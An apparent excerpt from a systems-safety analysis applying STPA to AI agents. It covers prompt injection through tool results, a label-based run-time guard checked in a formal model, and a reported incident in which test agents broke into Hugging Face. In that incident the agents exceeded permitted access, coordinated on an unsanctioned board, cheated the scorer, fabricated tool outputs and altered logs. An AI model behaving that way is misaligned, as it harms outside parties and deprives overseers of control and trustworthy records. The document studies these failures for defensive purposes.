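| Category | Why it fits | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate feedback | An adversary put the instruction in the tool result | Filter tool results |
| Unsafe input from another controller | The agent obeys the text as a command | Limit who can give commands |
| Misinterpreted feedback | The agent mistakes part of a document for an order | Train the agent to tell them apart |

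A tool result that reproduces the document accurately is correct feedback under the rule that placed the boundary after the pedestrian detector. The best label for the flaw is therefore misinterpreted feedback, because the agent has a false belief about who is giving it orders.

A different category, unsafe input from another controller, gives analysts the best guidance, provided they count anyone whose text can reach the agent as a possible controller. For the calendar agent, that includes everyone who can send the user an invitation.

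Filters and training reduce the risk but do not remove it. Doshi and colleagues note that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

One proposal is to put separate software between the agent and its tools. Data would carry labels such as "private", and the software would use them to decide whether to allow a tool call, block it or ask the user to confirm it. A rule that keeps private details out of emails to colleagues would work whether the agent had made a mistake or followed a hidden instruction. This is a form of run-time assurance, and engineers could write and inspect the rules without understanding the agent's neural network.

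Doshi and colleagues checked the idea in a formal model by searching all sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result depends on correct labels, and they had not yet built the software for a real agent.

Their method is evidence for STPA's early steps more than for its control-flaw categories, because they derive requirements from the losses that stakeholders want to avoid without first working out why an agent would make an unsafe tool call. They limit the method to agents with narrow tasks because precise requirements are hard to write for general-purpose ones.

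### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that the agents were looking for the solutions to a test of hacking ability they were taking. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

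METR and Redwood Research (2026), two independent research organisations, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that 700 of them joined the attack.

The main unsafe control actions are:

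- **UCA-H1:** The agents access another company's systems when nobody has authorised them to do so.
- **UCA-H2:** OpenAI continues the evaluations when agents have already exceeded their permitted access.

The causes below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The classifications are not OpenAI's.

| Cause | Loop | Scenario class | Flaw category |
|---|---|---|---|
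| Agents looked for ways to cheat | Agents | Controller | Control algorithm |
| Agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible | Agents | Controller | Control algorithm |
| Agents misjudged how the test would score them | Agents | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model |
| Agents treated messages from other agents as authorisation | Agents | Controller | Process model or unsafe input from another controller |
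| OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on these evaluations | OpenAI | Feedback | Inadequate feedback |
| Staff leading the response in early July did not know the significance of signs seen in May | OpenAI | Feedback or controller | Inadequate feedback or process model |
| The test environment did not keep the agents isolated | OpenAI | Execution or process | Control path or controlled process |

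The evidence is stronger for the agents' loop than for OpenAI's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt adds that their scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The evidence for the causes in OpenAI's loop therefore comes mostly from the company's own account.

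Under "wrong duration", STPA could have prompted analysts to ask what an agent would do if it could not solve a task, and so to consider agents that do not give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

The agents' mistake about the scorer shows how a false belief can make a bad objective more dangerous. Many agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They thought the scorer would also check how they had found the answers, so they continued the attack to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. With an accurate process model, the agents would still have cheated but might have stopped sooner.

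The agents' messages to one another raised the same problem as prompt injection, without an outside attacker. One agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, posted a go-ahead. OpenAI is now building training environments to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The incident also provides real examples of agents shaping feedback. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool outputs agents had deliberately produced. The false outputs investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and mainly wanted their cheating to look legitimate to the automatic scorer. Agents also altered some activity logs, but the investigators' transcripts came from a separate source, where they saw no successful changes. This supports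 keeping a record that agents cannot alter.

OpenAI learned of its agents' role late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI's own security alert came three days later, and OpenAI connected the two the day after that. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence than an actual warning would have been, especially because OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor for its retrospective review.

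OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that makes a tool call every ten seconds would make 180 calls in that time. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to make shutdown automatic, which would reduce this delay.

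The message board is the hardest part of the incident to classify. Leveson's 2004 outline includes controllers that fail to coordinate, but these agents coordinated when OpenAI wanted them to work separately. The agents created a connection between themselves while running, so a control diagram based on OpenAI's design would not show it, and the four classes would not cover it.

Analysts can look for such connections by asking what each agent can write that another could later read. Checking every pair is impractical because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, but engineers can list the services that agents share. Analysts using Barrett and colleagues' framework would be unlikely to ask this question, because the framework leaves out interactions between agents.

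Rare misbehaviour also matters more when agents are connected. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. If one agent in ten would otherwise do so, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about one such agent, on average, in a group of 1,200, and that agent could share what it found with the rest.
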